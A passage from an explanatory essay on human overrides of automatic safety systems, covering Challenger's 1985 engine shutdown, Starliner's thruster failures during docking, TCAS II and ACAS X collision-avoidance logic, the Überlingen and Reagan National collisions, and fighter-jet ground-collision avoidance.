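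This happened on the centre engine, where one sensor showed signs of failure two minutes into the flight and began to drift. The other failed completely at 3 minutes 31 seconds (3:41 according to the mission report), and the computer recognised the fault and disregarded that sensor. From then on, the drifting sensor alone could shut the engine down. At 5:43 its reading crossed the redline, and the computer switched off an engine that was almost certainly healthy. If the pump had really been hot, a valve that controlled its power should have moved and the pressures should have changed, but neither happened.

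Jenny Howard, the flight controller responsible for the engines, called out that the centre engine was down. Brian Perry, who was responsible for the trajectory, had to choose how to abort the launch. Challenger was about 58 nautical miles up and 275 from the launch site, too far along to return to Florida but fast enough to reach orbit on two engines. Perry also had to work out where its external fuel tank would fall after the crew released it. He concluded that Challenger should enter a lower orbit than planned, which NASA called an abort to orbit, and burn off some spare fuel to lose weight.

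The flight director, Cleon Lacefield, approved this. Dick Richards, who spoke to the crew, passed it on, and the commander, Gordon Fullerton, turned a dial and pressed a button. Twenty-five seconds after the engine had stopped, Challenger began to burn off about two tonnes of fuel. The team had practised a very similar failure three days earlier. If the engine had stopped even a few seconds sooner, Challenger might not have been able to reach orbit, and the crew might have had to make a high-speed landing in Zaragoza, Spain.

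### Where the switch should be

The crew had a switch that could stop the engine computers from shutting down engines. NASA called the temperature limits either "enabled" or "inhibited". Leaving them enabled was the cautious option, since a computer would shut down any engine that seemed to be overheating. Inhibiting them would prevent another false shutdown, but it was the risky option because if a pump really did overheat, the engine could explode before anyone stopped it.

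Howard kept reconsidering the position of the switch during the climb. She later said that one of her team's most important jobs was "to figure out where that switch should be". The table shows the switch's position at each stage and what losing another engine would have meant.

| Time after launch | If another engine stopped | Automatic shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 5:43 to about 7:00 | Challenger could not be sure of reaching land | Off |
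| About 7:00 to 8:08 | Challenger could land in Europe on one engine | On |
| After about 8:08 | Challenger could not land in Europe and also drop its tank safely | Off from 8:13 |

When the centre engine stopped, the system automatically inhibited the limits on the other two, because its designers had foreseen that bad sensors might shut down a second engine. At about seven minutes, Challenger became fast enough to cross the Atlantic on one engine. Howard then asked for the limits to be enabled again, since she didn't want to go without the protection unless she had to.

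Just over a minute later, Challenger lost that fallback because it was flying too fast to land in Europe on one engine and still dispose of the tank safely. Five seconds later, a sensor failed on another engine, number 3. Three of the six sensors had now failed, and the remaining one on engine 3 seemed to be failing too. Howard called "limits to inhibit". Lacefield repeated it to Richards, who repeated it to the crew.

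Howard had almost the same data as the engine computer, but she also knew that Challenger now had to reach orbit and needed two engines to do so. The engine computer had no information about landing sites or tanks, so it would have applied the same test at both 7:30, when a false shutdown would have meant an unplanned landing in Europe, and 8:30, when the result could have been much worse. Under the threshold rule, a larger chance of an explosion was worth accepting because the cautious option had become more harmful.

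She also had good reason to distrust the readings. Sensors of this type had failed on earlier flights, and two had already failed on this one. Two sensors per engine give much less protection when both have the same weakness.

It's less clear how much her call achieved. Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, said it might be wrong to say she saved the Shuttle, because it was very hard to know whether the sensor would have shut the engine down. But he thought the call could have saved it.

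The later mission report gives more reason for doubt. According to the newsletter, engine 3's remaining sensor rose to near the redline after the first one failed. In the mission report, one sensor drifted over the redline for about three seconds before its readings became implausible, and the other stayed within its limits. The newsletter's description of the centre engine implies that a computer with two working sensors shut an engine down only if both were over the redline. If so, engine 3 would probably have kept running with the limits enabled. Howard couldn't have known that at 8:13, when the good sensor might have failed at any moment.

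The harm a second shutdown would have caused is also uncertain. Perry said that after the seven-minute mark the crew always had an acceptable place to land, and that the problem was where the tank would go. His account suggests that a shutdown late in the ascent would have been more dangerous for people under the tank's path than for the astronauts. Holloway's remark suggests a greater danger to the Shuttle itself, which is hard to fully reconcile with Perry's account.

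The newsletter called the decision a gamble that a trained person could react to a real overheating as fast as a computer. That seems optimistic, because the computer needed only three readings, one second apart, while Howard would have had to notice the problem, judge it and send an instruction to the crew through two other people. The stronger argument for her decision is that a real overheating was unlikely, given the sensors' record and the normal pressures, so the slower reaction would probably never matter.

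The two engines ran until 9 minutes 42 seconds after launch and left Challenger 110 feet per second short of its target speed. It made up the difference with its smaller manoeuvring engines. The crew raised the orbit over the following hours and stayed in space a day longer than planned. NASA decided to fly a new type of sensor on the next mission.

### Starliner at 200 metres

After retiring the Shuttle in 2011, NASA paid two companies, SpaceX and Boeing, to develop capsules for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX's Crew Dragon has carried crews since 2020. Boeing's Starliner first launched with a crew on 5 June 2024, carrying NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. NASA's controllers in Houston flew the mission on Boeing's behalf.

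A capsule docks by moving very slowly into contact with the station at the right angle. Small thrusters push it forwards and back, left and right, and up and down, and turn it about three axes. Engineers call this six-degree-of-freedom control.

On 6 June, as Starliner approached the station, its fault-detection software switched off five thrusters. Wilmore described the sequence in an Ars Technica interview that Fox News reported. One thruster dropped out, then a second as the capsule got closer. He said such failures would normally have ended the docking attempt, but NASA waived the flight rules and let it continue. When the fourth thruster dropped out, Starliner could no longer move forward.

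Wilmore still had some control over Starliner's other movements, but he didn't know how far he could rely on it. In an F-18 fighter, he explained, the pilot moves the stick and a computer works out how to keep the aircraft balanced. He had never had reason to ask how Starliner's computers did this after thrusters failed. "I don't know that we can come back to Earth at that point," he recalled, and he thought they probably couldn't.

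While the crew manually held Starliner at a planned stopping point 200 metres from the station, controllers checked whether the thrusters still worked. They ran hot-fire tests, in which a thruster fires briefly so engineers can measure its response. According to NASA's *Boeing's Crew Flight Test on Starliner Docks to Station*, the tests allowed the team to switch four of the five back on. That restored the required fault tolerance, meaning the number of further failures the capsule could suffer without losing a vital function. Starliner then resumed flying itself and, after a final systems check by the team at 10 metres, docked at 1:34 p.m. Eastern time.

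The hot-fire tests resemble the second thermometer in the chemical plant, since they took little time and could change the decision. Challenger's controllers had a computer that recalculated their abort options every second, but at the station, the time available depended on whether another thruster failed or the radio link dropped. Williams remembered that both astronauts wondered what would happen if they lost contact with the controllers on the ground, who were sending the commands.

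Challenger's pumps were probably fine and its sensors were wrong, whereas Starliner's thrusters were failing. According to the investigators' findings, reprinted in SpaceQ (2026), the most probable causes included propellant turning partly to vapour and Teflon parts bulging inside the valves, which reduced the flow of propellant. Controllers could switch the thrusters back on because the thrusters had recovered enough to be useful, though Scientific American reports that no one could fully explain how.

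### Why backing away was dangerous

The rules for approaching the station normally make retreat easy. Van Cise explained in the podcast that Starliner checks at two points for a command authorising it to proceed, and goes into a parking orbit if there isn't one. Once a visiting spacecraft enters the station's airspace, the final say belongs to the station's flight director, who is responsible for the people a collision would hurt. Starliner's team therefore has to ask the director for permission to come closer.

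Retreat is a good default as long as the capsule can retreat safely, but on 6 June the thrusters Starliner needed to retreat were failing. They sat in pods that held more heat than engineers had expected, and firing them added to the heat. In the worst case, according to Scientific American, failures like these could have caused Starliner to hit and breach the station, or to tumble in the atmosphere until it burned up.

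NASA's investigators later endorsed the choice to dock Starliner. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports their finding that backing off for another attempt or returning straight to Earth could have made the thruster problems worse, and that either would have carried a "higher risk to loss of life".

The waiver is harder to judge than the docking. After the fourth failure, there was a strong argument that returning to Earth was no safer than docking, but by Wilmore's account NASA had waived the rules earlier, before the failures that took away forward movement. After the second failure, Starliner still had full control and could presumably have backed away, so a critic could say that the waiver let a damaged capsule get closer to the station while it was losing the thrusters it needed to leave. The best reply is that a retreat would have used the same thrusters, and that five failures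 might have been worse midway through a journey home than 200 metres from the station. Astronauts' and officials' accounts don't make clear how much of this the controllers had worked out when they granted the waiver. Investigators established the likely role of heat only afterwards, with the help of ground tests.

A rule that counts failures also works badly when the failures are related. Thrusters of the same design that overheat in the same manoeuvres tend to fail together. If each thruster instead had an independent 1% chance of failing during an approach, four particular thrusters would all fail about once in 100 million approaches, and a crew that had lost two could reasonably expect to keep the rest. Because the failures were related, the second was a warning that more were likely, and both continuing and backing away were more dangerous than a crew would judge from the count alone.

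NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, defended the controllers when he published the investigation in February 2026. In a letter that NASASpaceflight (2026) quotes, he wrote that "flight rules were appropriately challenged" and that controllers and crew had shown extraordinary professionalism. He said the mission could have ended very differently if they had made other decisions or failed to recover the thrusters.

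### The choices that led there

In the same letter, Isaacman severely criticized almost everything else. He thought skilled people had rescued a flight that NASA and Boeing should not have allowed to get into that position.

NASA had set up an independent team in February 2025, and the team finished its work that November, before Isaacman took office. Its conclusions therefore didn't depend on him, although the public letter and the decision to accept its recommendations did. The timing matters a little because he had twice flown on the rival Crew Dragon and was criticising decisions made under a predecessor.

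Their 311-page report traces the thruster problem back years:

- Before Starliner's first test flight in 2019, tests indicated that the thrusters might get hotter than the conditions for which Boeing had qualified them.
- On that flight, which carried no crew, a clock error made the capsule fire its thrusters far too much, and ten of them failed.
- On the second uncrewed flight, in 2022, three thrusters at the rear of the service module failed. Starliner still reached the station.

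NASA and Boeing investigated both flights. According to Isaacman, they often stopped at the immediate cause, fixed that, or accepted the problem as unexplained. NASA then agreed to fly astronauts despite the outstanding thruster risk. The investigators wrote that this decision left the heat problem unresolved and mischaracterised its seriousness.

This was a formal risk acceptance, like the waiver, but the people who made it could have kept Starliner on the ground. Delay would have been expensive and embarrassing, but Crew Dragon was already taking astronauts to the station, so nobody would have been stranded. Because delay was such a mild alternative, only a small chance of losing the crew was worth accepting. By the time Starliner was 200 metres from the station with five thrusters off, every option carried a risk of death.

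The investigators objected mainly to how the programme had reached its decision to launch. It had accepted a risk that it didn't understand. Someone defending the launch could say, with some justification, that test flights exist to expose problems and that the 2022 flight had docked despite its failures. But that docking couldn't show how many thrusters would fail next time.

The three root causes the investigators identified were all organisational. NASA had supervised Boeing too lightly to learn enough about the capsule. Boeing's engineering process had allowed thrusters to operate outside their qualified range. NASA's commercial crew programme wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted greater risk. According to SpaceQ's extracts, staff also saw the leaders of the programme and of Boeing's team as "overly risk-tolerant" and dismissive of dissent.

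Schedules made this worse. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, which left little time for a test that might take a year. The team went through more than thirty scheduled launch attempts, which the report links to mounting pressure and "decision fatigue".

NASA also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap* (2026) explains that an accident qualifies if it costs at least $2 million, destroys a crewed craft or involves an unexpected departure from controlled flight. Starliner's problems cost about $200 million, and it had lost full control near the station. The label can mislead because it also covers the losses of the Shuttles Challenger and Columbia, while nobody was hurt on Starliner.

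SpaceQ reports that NASA did not declare a mishap or a close call after Starliner docked, and that its safety advisory panel found this left people unsure who had the authority to decide and who was responsible for the risk. NASA requires one named person to accept each risk, but this helps little if nobody is sure which procedure they are following. The panel recommended that NASA make prompt declarations mandatory.

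### Bringing the capsule home

Once Starliner docked, the immediate emergency was over, but NASA still had to decide whether Wilmore and Williams should return in it. They could live on the station for months, so engineers had time to fire the thrusters in orbit and test others on the ground.

Having more time didn't make the Starliner decision orderly. People who attended the meetings told investigators about yelling and about leaders who seemed to be lobbying for the capsule. Technical teams said they had too little time between meetings to analyse the data. Some participants felt that NASA's doubters had to prove Starliner unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. This matters because the burden of proof can determine the decision when nobody can reliably estimate the chance of failure.

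NASA chose the cautious option and brought Starliner back empty in September 2024. The astronauts came home on a Crew Dragon the following March, after 286 days in space on a trip they had expected to last about ten. Starliner landed safely, so they would probably have survived the journey in it, but one of the thrusters on the crew module failed during the descent. The investigators concluded that a crew would have died if the only backup thruster for that direction of control had also failed.

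Isaacman has said that NASA won't fly astronauts on Starliner again until engineers have understood and corrected the causes. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reports that an uncrewed cargo flight is due in January 2027. If it goes well, NASA and Boeing hope to fly a crew in mid-2028 with redesigned valves, according to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck*.

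Controllers made a choice much like Howard's for the empty Starliner capsule's return in 2024, when they disabled the software that switches off malfunctioning thrusters, The Space Review reported after the landing. Their reasoning was presumably similar, since a capsule that has begun its descent can't go back to the station, and a weak thruster may be better than none. Two thrusters ran hotter than expected during the deorbit burn but kept working. Steve Stich, who managed the programme for NASA, didn't immediately know whether the software would have turned them off.

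## Airliner collision avoidance: when to order a climb or descend

Howard and the Starliner team set automatic protections aside because they had information that the computers lacked. When airliners are at risk of colliding, however, the usual rule is to obey the computer. Every large airliner carries one that tracks nearby aircraft, and when it issues an instruction to climb or descend, the pilots must follow it even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite.

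An instruction to climb or descend is called a resolution advisory. Issuing one is the risky option, because the maneuver can prevent a collision but can also take an aircraft into the path of one it would have missed. The cautious option is to stay on course and keep tracking the other aircraft. This avoids disturbing a flight that is probably safe, and the system can still issue the advisory in the next few seconds if needed.

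### TCAS II and its fixed rules

Airliners today use a computer called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II. The FAA began requiring TCAS on large airliners in 1989, after a 1986 collision between an airliner and a small plane over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. TCAS II sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically, and uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance and altitude.

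*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes how TCAS II decides when to order a climb or descent. The system divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed to get tau, an estimate of the time until closest approach. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so when they are 6 nautical miles apart, tau is 24 seconds. TCAS II uses a similar calculation to estimate when they will be at the same height. It issues a resolution advisory if it projects that, within a set time, the aircraft could come too close horizontally with too little height between them.

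Tau is misleading when the gap is closing slowly. An aircraft half a mile away and closing at 36 knots has a tau of 50 seconds, but a slight turn could bring it much closer much sooner. TCAS II therefore uses a modified tau, which allows for the other aircraft accelerating towards the TCAS aircraft. The time limits are also generally longer at higher altitudes, so advisories come earlier.

Pilots usually get a traffic advisory first, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that prompts them to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. If a resolution advisory follows, the system assumes the pilot will start responding within five seconds. It can later strengthen the advisory, for example from a climb of 1,500 feet per minute to 2,500, or weaken or reverse it. It gives only vertical instructions.

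When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two computers must choose opposite directions. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) explains that a computer that selects a climb sends the other aircraft a "do not climb" message, and the first selection normally stands. If both computers select the same direction at once, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its selection and the other switches. The computers repeat these messages every second. As of 2013, this exchange had no known failures.

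The weakness of TCAS II is its assumption that aircraft will continue in a straight line. Engineers have added many hand-written rules for when they don't, and Kochenderfer and colleagues note that nobody can now reconstruct the justification for some of them. Changing one rule can affect others unexpectedly, and the latest version, 7.1, took nearly six years to develop and validate despite containing only a few changes.

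### What ACAS X calculates

In 2009 the FAA began formal research on a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described how aircraft and pilots behave and how bad each outcome would be, then had a computer work out the best action for every situation in advance. They used this method in place of writing rules about when to alert.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, demonstrated the method on a simplified problem with one equipped aircraft and one unequipped intruder. Seven numbers describe each situation. The four vertical ones are the height difference, each aircraft's rate of climb or descent, and the status of any advisory, including how soon the pilot will act on it. The three horizontal ones are the distance between the aircraft, their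 relative speed and the direction of their relative motion.

The program also uses a model of how the pilot and both aircraft will behave. In the model, the pilot takes five seconds to begin responding to a first advisory and three seconds for later ones, then accelerates at a quarter or a third of the strength of gravity. Until the pilot responds, both aircraft make small random changes in speed and altitude. The program therefore weighs many possible paths, whereas TCAS II projects one straight line.

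Finally, the engineers assigned a cost to each event:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near miss (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) | 1 |
| Issuing an advisory | 0.001 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

A near miss carries the same penalty as 1,000 advisories, and a reversal carries the same penalty as ten advisories. The small negative penalty in the last row rewards the system for ending an advisory once the danger has passed.

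### One step by hand

To illustrate with invented numbers in the same ratio, suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 10. Alerting now leaves a 0.01% chance of collision, which adds an average penalty of 1, for a total of 11.

If the computer waits one second, the other aircraft may turn away, and then there is no penalty. If the aircraft doesn't turn away, the computer has to alert after all, and the pilot has less time to respond. The chance of collision is then 0.2%, which adds a penalty of 20 to the 10 for the alert, for a total of 30. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 30 multiplied by the chance that the threat persists. This is less than the 11 for alerting immediately if that chance is below 11/30, or about 37%, so the computer should wait if the threat has more than about a 63% chance of clearing.

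The penalty for issuing an alert strongly affects whether it is better to wait. Without that penalty, alerting now would have a total penalty of 1 and alerting late 20, so waiting would be better only if the threat were more than 95% likely to clear. A penalty of 20 per alert would raise those totals to 21 and 40, and waiting would be better if the threat were more than 47.5% likely to clear.

Suppose the threat has a 70% chance of clearing. Waiting then has an expected penalty of 9, and the computer records "wait, 9" for this situation. It can now work out what to do one second earlier. If waiting at that point is equally likely to lead to this situation or to the threat clearing, its expected penalty is half of 9, or 4.5, while the penalty for alerting is at least 10. So the computer records "wait, 4.5" and moves back another second.

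Dynamic programming is this backward calculation done for every situation. The program starts at the moment when the aircraft are closest horizontally, where the cost is 1 if they are within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise. It then steps back one second at a time, using this formula:

V(k, s) = the lowest value, over all actions a, of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(k − 1, s′)]

V(k, s) is the lowest average cost the system can achieve from situation s with k seconds left. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′ one second later, and Σ adds up the terms for all such situations. Each calculation needs only the values for one second later, which the program already has.

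Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos worked this calculation back 39 steps for about 213,000 combinations of the vertical variables, which took less than two minutes on one processor core. A separate calculation estimated how soon the aircraft might meet horizontally. Splitting the problem this way reduced the stored tables from more than a terabyte to about 500 megabytes. In flight, the computer only looks up each option's penalties, averages them over the possible meeting times and chooses the option with the lowest average.

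Some results look odd but make sense. The program sometimes issues a climb advisory when the other aircraft is slightly above, because its own aircraft is already climbing and there isn't time to reverse. It also issues no first advisory in the last five seconds before the aircraft meet, when the pilot could no longer respond.

In one simulated encounter, the program gave close scores to a descent (0.00928), no advisory (0.00972) and a climb (0.0113), where lower is better. It advised the descent, but the intruder then began to descend faster, and three seconds later the program reversed its advisory to a climb. The aircraft passed 595 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS II issued its first advisory 13 seconds earlier, reversed it and strengthened it, and the aircraft passed 44 feet apart vertically.

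Across a million simulated encounters, the new logic had 2 near misses and TCAS II had 101. The new logic issued about half as many alerts and reversed its instructions 1,242 times, compared with 193,582 times for TCAS II. These results overstate its advantage, because the encounters came from the same model of aircraft movement used to compute the new logic's responses in advance, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos themselves call for tests on more realistic encounters.

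### Tuning the costs

Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, tested safety on millions of encounters generated by a model based on nine months of US radar data. They tested alerts by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters that a monitoring programme had recorded around 21 busy US areas.

The engineers revised the costs nine times in fifteen months. The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS II, and in one encounter it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. The engineers raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite. Early versions also ordered too many climbs and descents when a milder advisory would have been enough, so the engineers added a cost that grew with the difference between what the aircraft was doing and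 what the advisory required.

The risk ratio measures safety as the number of near misses with the system divided by the number without it. The ratio was 3.6% for TCAS II and 1.5% for the final version of ACAS X. For every 1,000 near misses that would happen with no system, there would be about 36 with TCAS II and about 15 with ACAS X. TCAS II would itself cause nearly half of the 36, which is why an advisory counts as a risky option even though it makes flying much safer overall.

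The final version also ordered 28% fewer disruptive climbs and descents and about two-thirds fewer reversals. Total alerts fell by 50% or 59% (the paper gives both figures). The true reduction in alerts is probably smaller, because the recorded encounters came from a programme that monitors TCAS II advisories and would largely leave out those in which only ACAS X would alert.

The 59% reduction in risk from 2013 isn't settled, because a later estimate of the safety benefit is smaller. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), FAA studies published in 2021 found that the airliner version of ACAS X improves safety by 20% and reduces alerts by 65%. The lower safety figure doesn't show that ACAS X got worse, since the later studies may have used different encounters and a later version of the system.

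Majumdar and Pavone worried about designers who adjust harm values until a robot's behaviour looks right, which fairly describes this tuning. Taken literally, an infinite cost for a second reversal means that the system should accept a collision rather than reverse twice. The engineers chose it because pilots who hear several contradictory instructions in a row may not follow any of them. They also checked the behaviour on far more cases than most designers can. But the final costs no longer express how bad anyone thinks each event is, so they are not a considered judgment about how many alerts a life is worth.

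### Überlingen: two sets of orders

TCAS II's coordination works only if both crews follow their advisories. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev was carrying 69 people, most of them Russian schoolchildren, and the Boeing had two pilots aboard. One controller in Zurich was handling the area from two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians had shut off the visual conflict warning and the main telephone lines for maintenance, and the controller was busy with a delayed flight elsewhere.

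| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS II issues a climb to the Tupolev and a descent to the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | The Boeing's advisory strengthens to a faster descent |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on a TCAS advisory |
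| 8 | The Tupolev's advisory strengthens to a faster climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory. In the Tupolev, the first officer pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and another pilot answered that the controller was telling them to descend. The crew kept descending, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller hadn't known about either advisory and hadn't taken in the Boeing crew's report.

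The crews would probably have avoided a collision if both had followed the controller or both had followed the computer. The controller had given the Boeing no new altitude, so if its crew had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed below. If the Tupolev had climbed as the computer instructed, the two aircraft would have moved apart by about 50 feet every second once both had reached 1,500 feet per minute. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the computer, so both aircraft descended.

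It's hard to blame the Tupolev's crew for much of this. They had already begun to follow the controller's instruction, which came seven seconds before the advisory. German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. There had also been a warning seventeen months earlier, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of an advisory to climb.

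In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. Engineers also improved how TCAS II reverses its advisories in version 7.1, so that it works better when the other aircraft moves the wrong way.

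Giving the computer precedence makes sense mainly because it coordinates with the other aircraft, while a controller may be speaking to only one of the aircraft. It also has newer information, updated every second. The controller often knows more about the wider traffic, but that matters less when a collision is half a minute away.

### How often pilots comply

Simulations of ACAS X generally assume that pilots follow instructions within five seconds. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, reported that only about one in eight pilots near Boston who received an advisory to climb responded as quickly and strongly as TCAS II assumes. Nearly two-thirds moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and about a quarter moved in the opposite direction.

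These figures predate ACAS X and cover one area, and they don't mean that a quarter of pilots were reckless. Kuchar and Drumm believed some of them had seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to climb. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80% of TCAS alerts in the United States happen during normal operations. About half occur when pilots deliberately pass 500 feet above or below an aircraft they are expected to see. TCAS II doesn't allow for these arrangements, and pilots and controllers often regard the resulting advisories as nuisance alerts.

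Pilots are also reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them, even when crossing its altitude early is the safest course, and a sudden reversal can confuse them. Engineers therefore have to consider more than inconvenience when they set the penalty for an alert, because each unnecessary advisory gives pilots another reason to doubt the next one.

Relying on sight is risky because a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft or may not have found the right one yet. The other crew may also be following a coordinated advisory that depends on both aircraft moving as instructed.

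### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet operating as American Airlines flight 5342 collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died.

The helicopter's crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear of it. The NTSB thinks the instructor on board probably had a habit of giving this reply before finding the other aircraft. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked much of the message.

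TCAS II on the jet issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. The pilots were turning to line up with a short runway in gusting wind at night, and they had been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. They saw the helicopter about one second before the collision. Investigators later had two crews fly the approach in a simulator and look for traffic when the same advisory sounded. One captain ended up too high and decided to abandon the landing.

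No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS II blocks them below 900 feet above the ground during a descent and below 1,100 feet during a climb. Its designers set these limits to prevent nuisance alerts. At the time, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. A pilot who obeyed would have broken off a safe landing, which might have happened many times a day at a busy airport.

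Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes this kind of false alarm easier to prevent, but according to the NTSB, nobody adjusted the limits to use this information. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots for the altitude below which TCAS II blocks resolution advisories, and only one knew it.

Lincoln Laboratory replayed the encounter at least 100 times for each combination of equipment and limits, varying the errors in the aircraft's measured positions. The table gives the results, with near misses as defined earlier.

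| Equipment | Lowest altitude for the jet's resolution advisories | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X on the jet | As now | No resolution advisory, but an earlier traffic advisory |
| TCAS II on the jet | 300 feet | Risk of a near miss more than 65% lower |
| ACAS X on the jet | 300 feet | Risk more than 90% lower |
| TCAS II on the jet, draft helicopter version of ACAS X on the Black Hawk | As now | Risk more than 50% lower |

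The altitude limit therefore mattered more than which collision-avoidance computer the jet carried. ACAS X keeps the same limits, so its better calculations would only have produced a traffic advisory about eight seconds sooner.

The simulated pilots obeyed every resolution advisory within five seconds, which is optimistic given the Boston figures. The NTSB thinks this crew probably would have complied, since their airline trained them to respond promptly even when an advisory contradicted a controller's instructions. The NTSB says only that an advisory "may have prevented the collision", and the simulations support that limited claim.

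Replaying one encounter that ended in disaster doesn't show that lower altitude limits for advisories would be safer overall, because they would also produce advisories during landings that would have ended safely. Around Reagan National, helicopters and planes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. If even a modest share of these encounters led to sudden climbs close to the ground, pilots would have to abandon many landings in crowded airspace and might start to ignore the advisories.

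The controllers at Reagan National already had a similar problem with their own conflict alert. It was audible during 18 of their transmissions in the half hour before the collision, and the NTSB cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisances.

The NTSB is accordingly cautious in its letter to the FAA (2026). It asks the agency to evaluate whether the limits in ACAS X can be lowered safely, and to require the change on airliners only if they can. It also wants ACAS X installed on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. That will take time. European regulators accepted the system only in 2025, and when the NTSB finished its report in January 2026, no airline was using it, although the standards for the airliner version dated from 2018. The standards for helicopters were still in draft at that point.

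### The dispute over the ALERT Act

Much of the argument in Congress has been about ADS-B In, a simpler technology that receives the position broadcasts most aircraft in busy US airspace must send through a system called ADS-B Out. ADS-B In can display nearby traffic and announce its location, but it doesn't issue instructions to climb or descend. The NTSB calculated that it would have given the jet's crew a first warning 59 seconds before the collision, including the helicopter's direction and distance. The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B Out, but ground stations could have relayed its position from radar.

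In December 2025, the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. The House voted 264 to 133 in favor in February 2026, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under a fast-track procedure. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports that the Pentagon had withdrawn its support days earlier, citing cost and security. AVweb's *House Fails To Advance ROTOR Act* reports that opponents also objected that the bill addressed only one of the NTSB's major recommendations and tied aviation to a single technology.

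House committee leaders instead proposed the ALERT Act, which they said covered all 50 recommendations. The NTSB (2026) said it couldn't support the bill as introduced, objecting that it required some aircraft to carry equipment "capable" of receiving ADS-B broadcasts without requiring that the equipment work. The bill also required the FAA to evaluate lower altitude limits, but sent the results to a committee of manufacturers, industry and labour representatives, with no seat for the NTSB.

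After the House amended the bill, the NTSB said the new version would address the recommendations, and the House passed it in April, 396 to 10. In March, the main pilots' union had still declined to support the bill because it didn't require a full ADS-B In system on airliners, according to AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*. Victims' families objected that the bill relied on collision-prevention technology that wasn't ready to install, and they feared this would lead to waivers and delays.

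The families had a good argument about timing, since some airliners already use ADS-B In, while no airline had ACAS X. But a traffic display leaves the pilots to decide what to do, and the crew of flight 5342 had little attention to spare. Requiring the display soon needn't delay work on ACAS X's advisories, which address a different part of the problem.

On 17 November 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced an agreement with the House to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*). Cruz expected Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year. The rules for military aircraft were still under negotiation the next day (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

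## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

TCAS II and ACAS X give instructions but leave the flying to the pilot, so they can't help a fighter pilot who has passed out. In a tight turn, a pilot can feel eight or nine times the force of gravity (8 or 9 g), which drains blood from the brain and can cause unconsciousness with little warning. Other pilots lose track of which way is up or concentrate too hard on a target. When a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot didn't notice the danger or couldn't respond in time, the US military calls it controlled flight into terrain. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of deaths in F-16s to it.

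The laboratory, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin spent about thirty years developing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It takes the controls and pulls the aircraft up when the pilot appears to have run out of time to prevent a crash. Taking over is the risky option because it can ruin an attack, and a computer with bad data could fly the aircraft into the ground. The cautious option is to leave the pilot flying, which is nearly always right because fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose.

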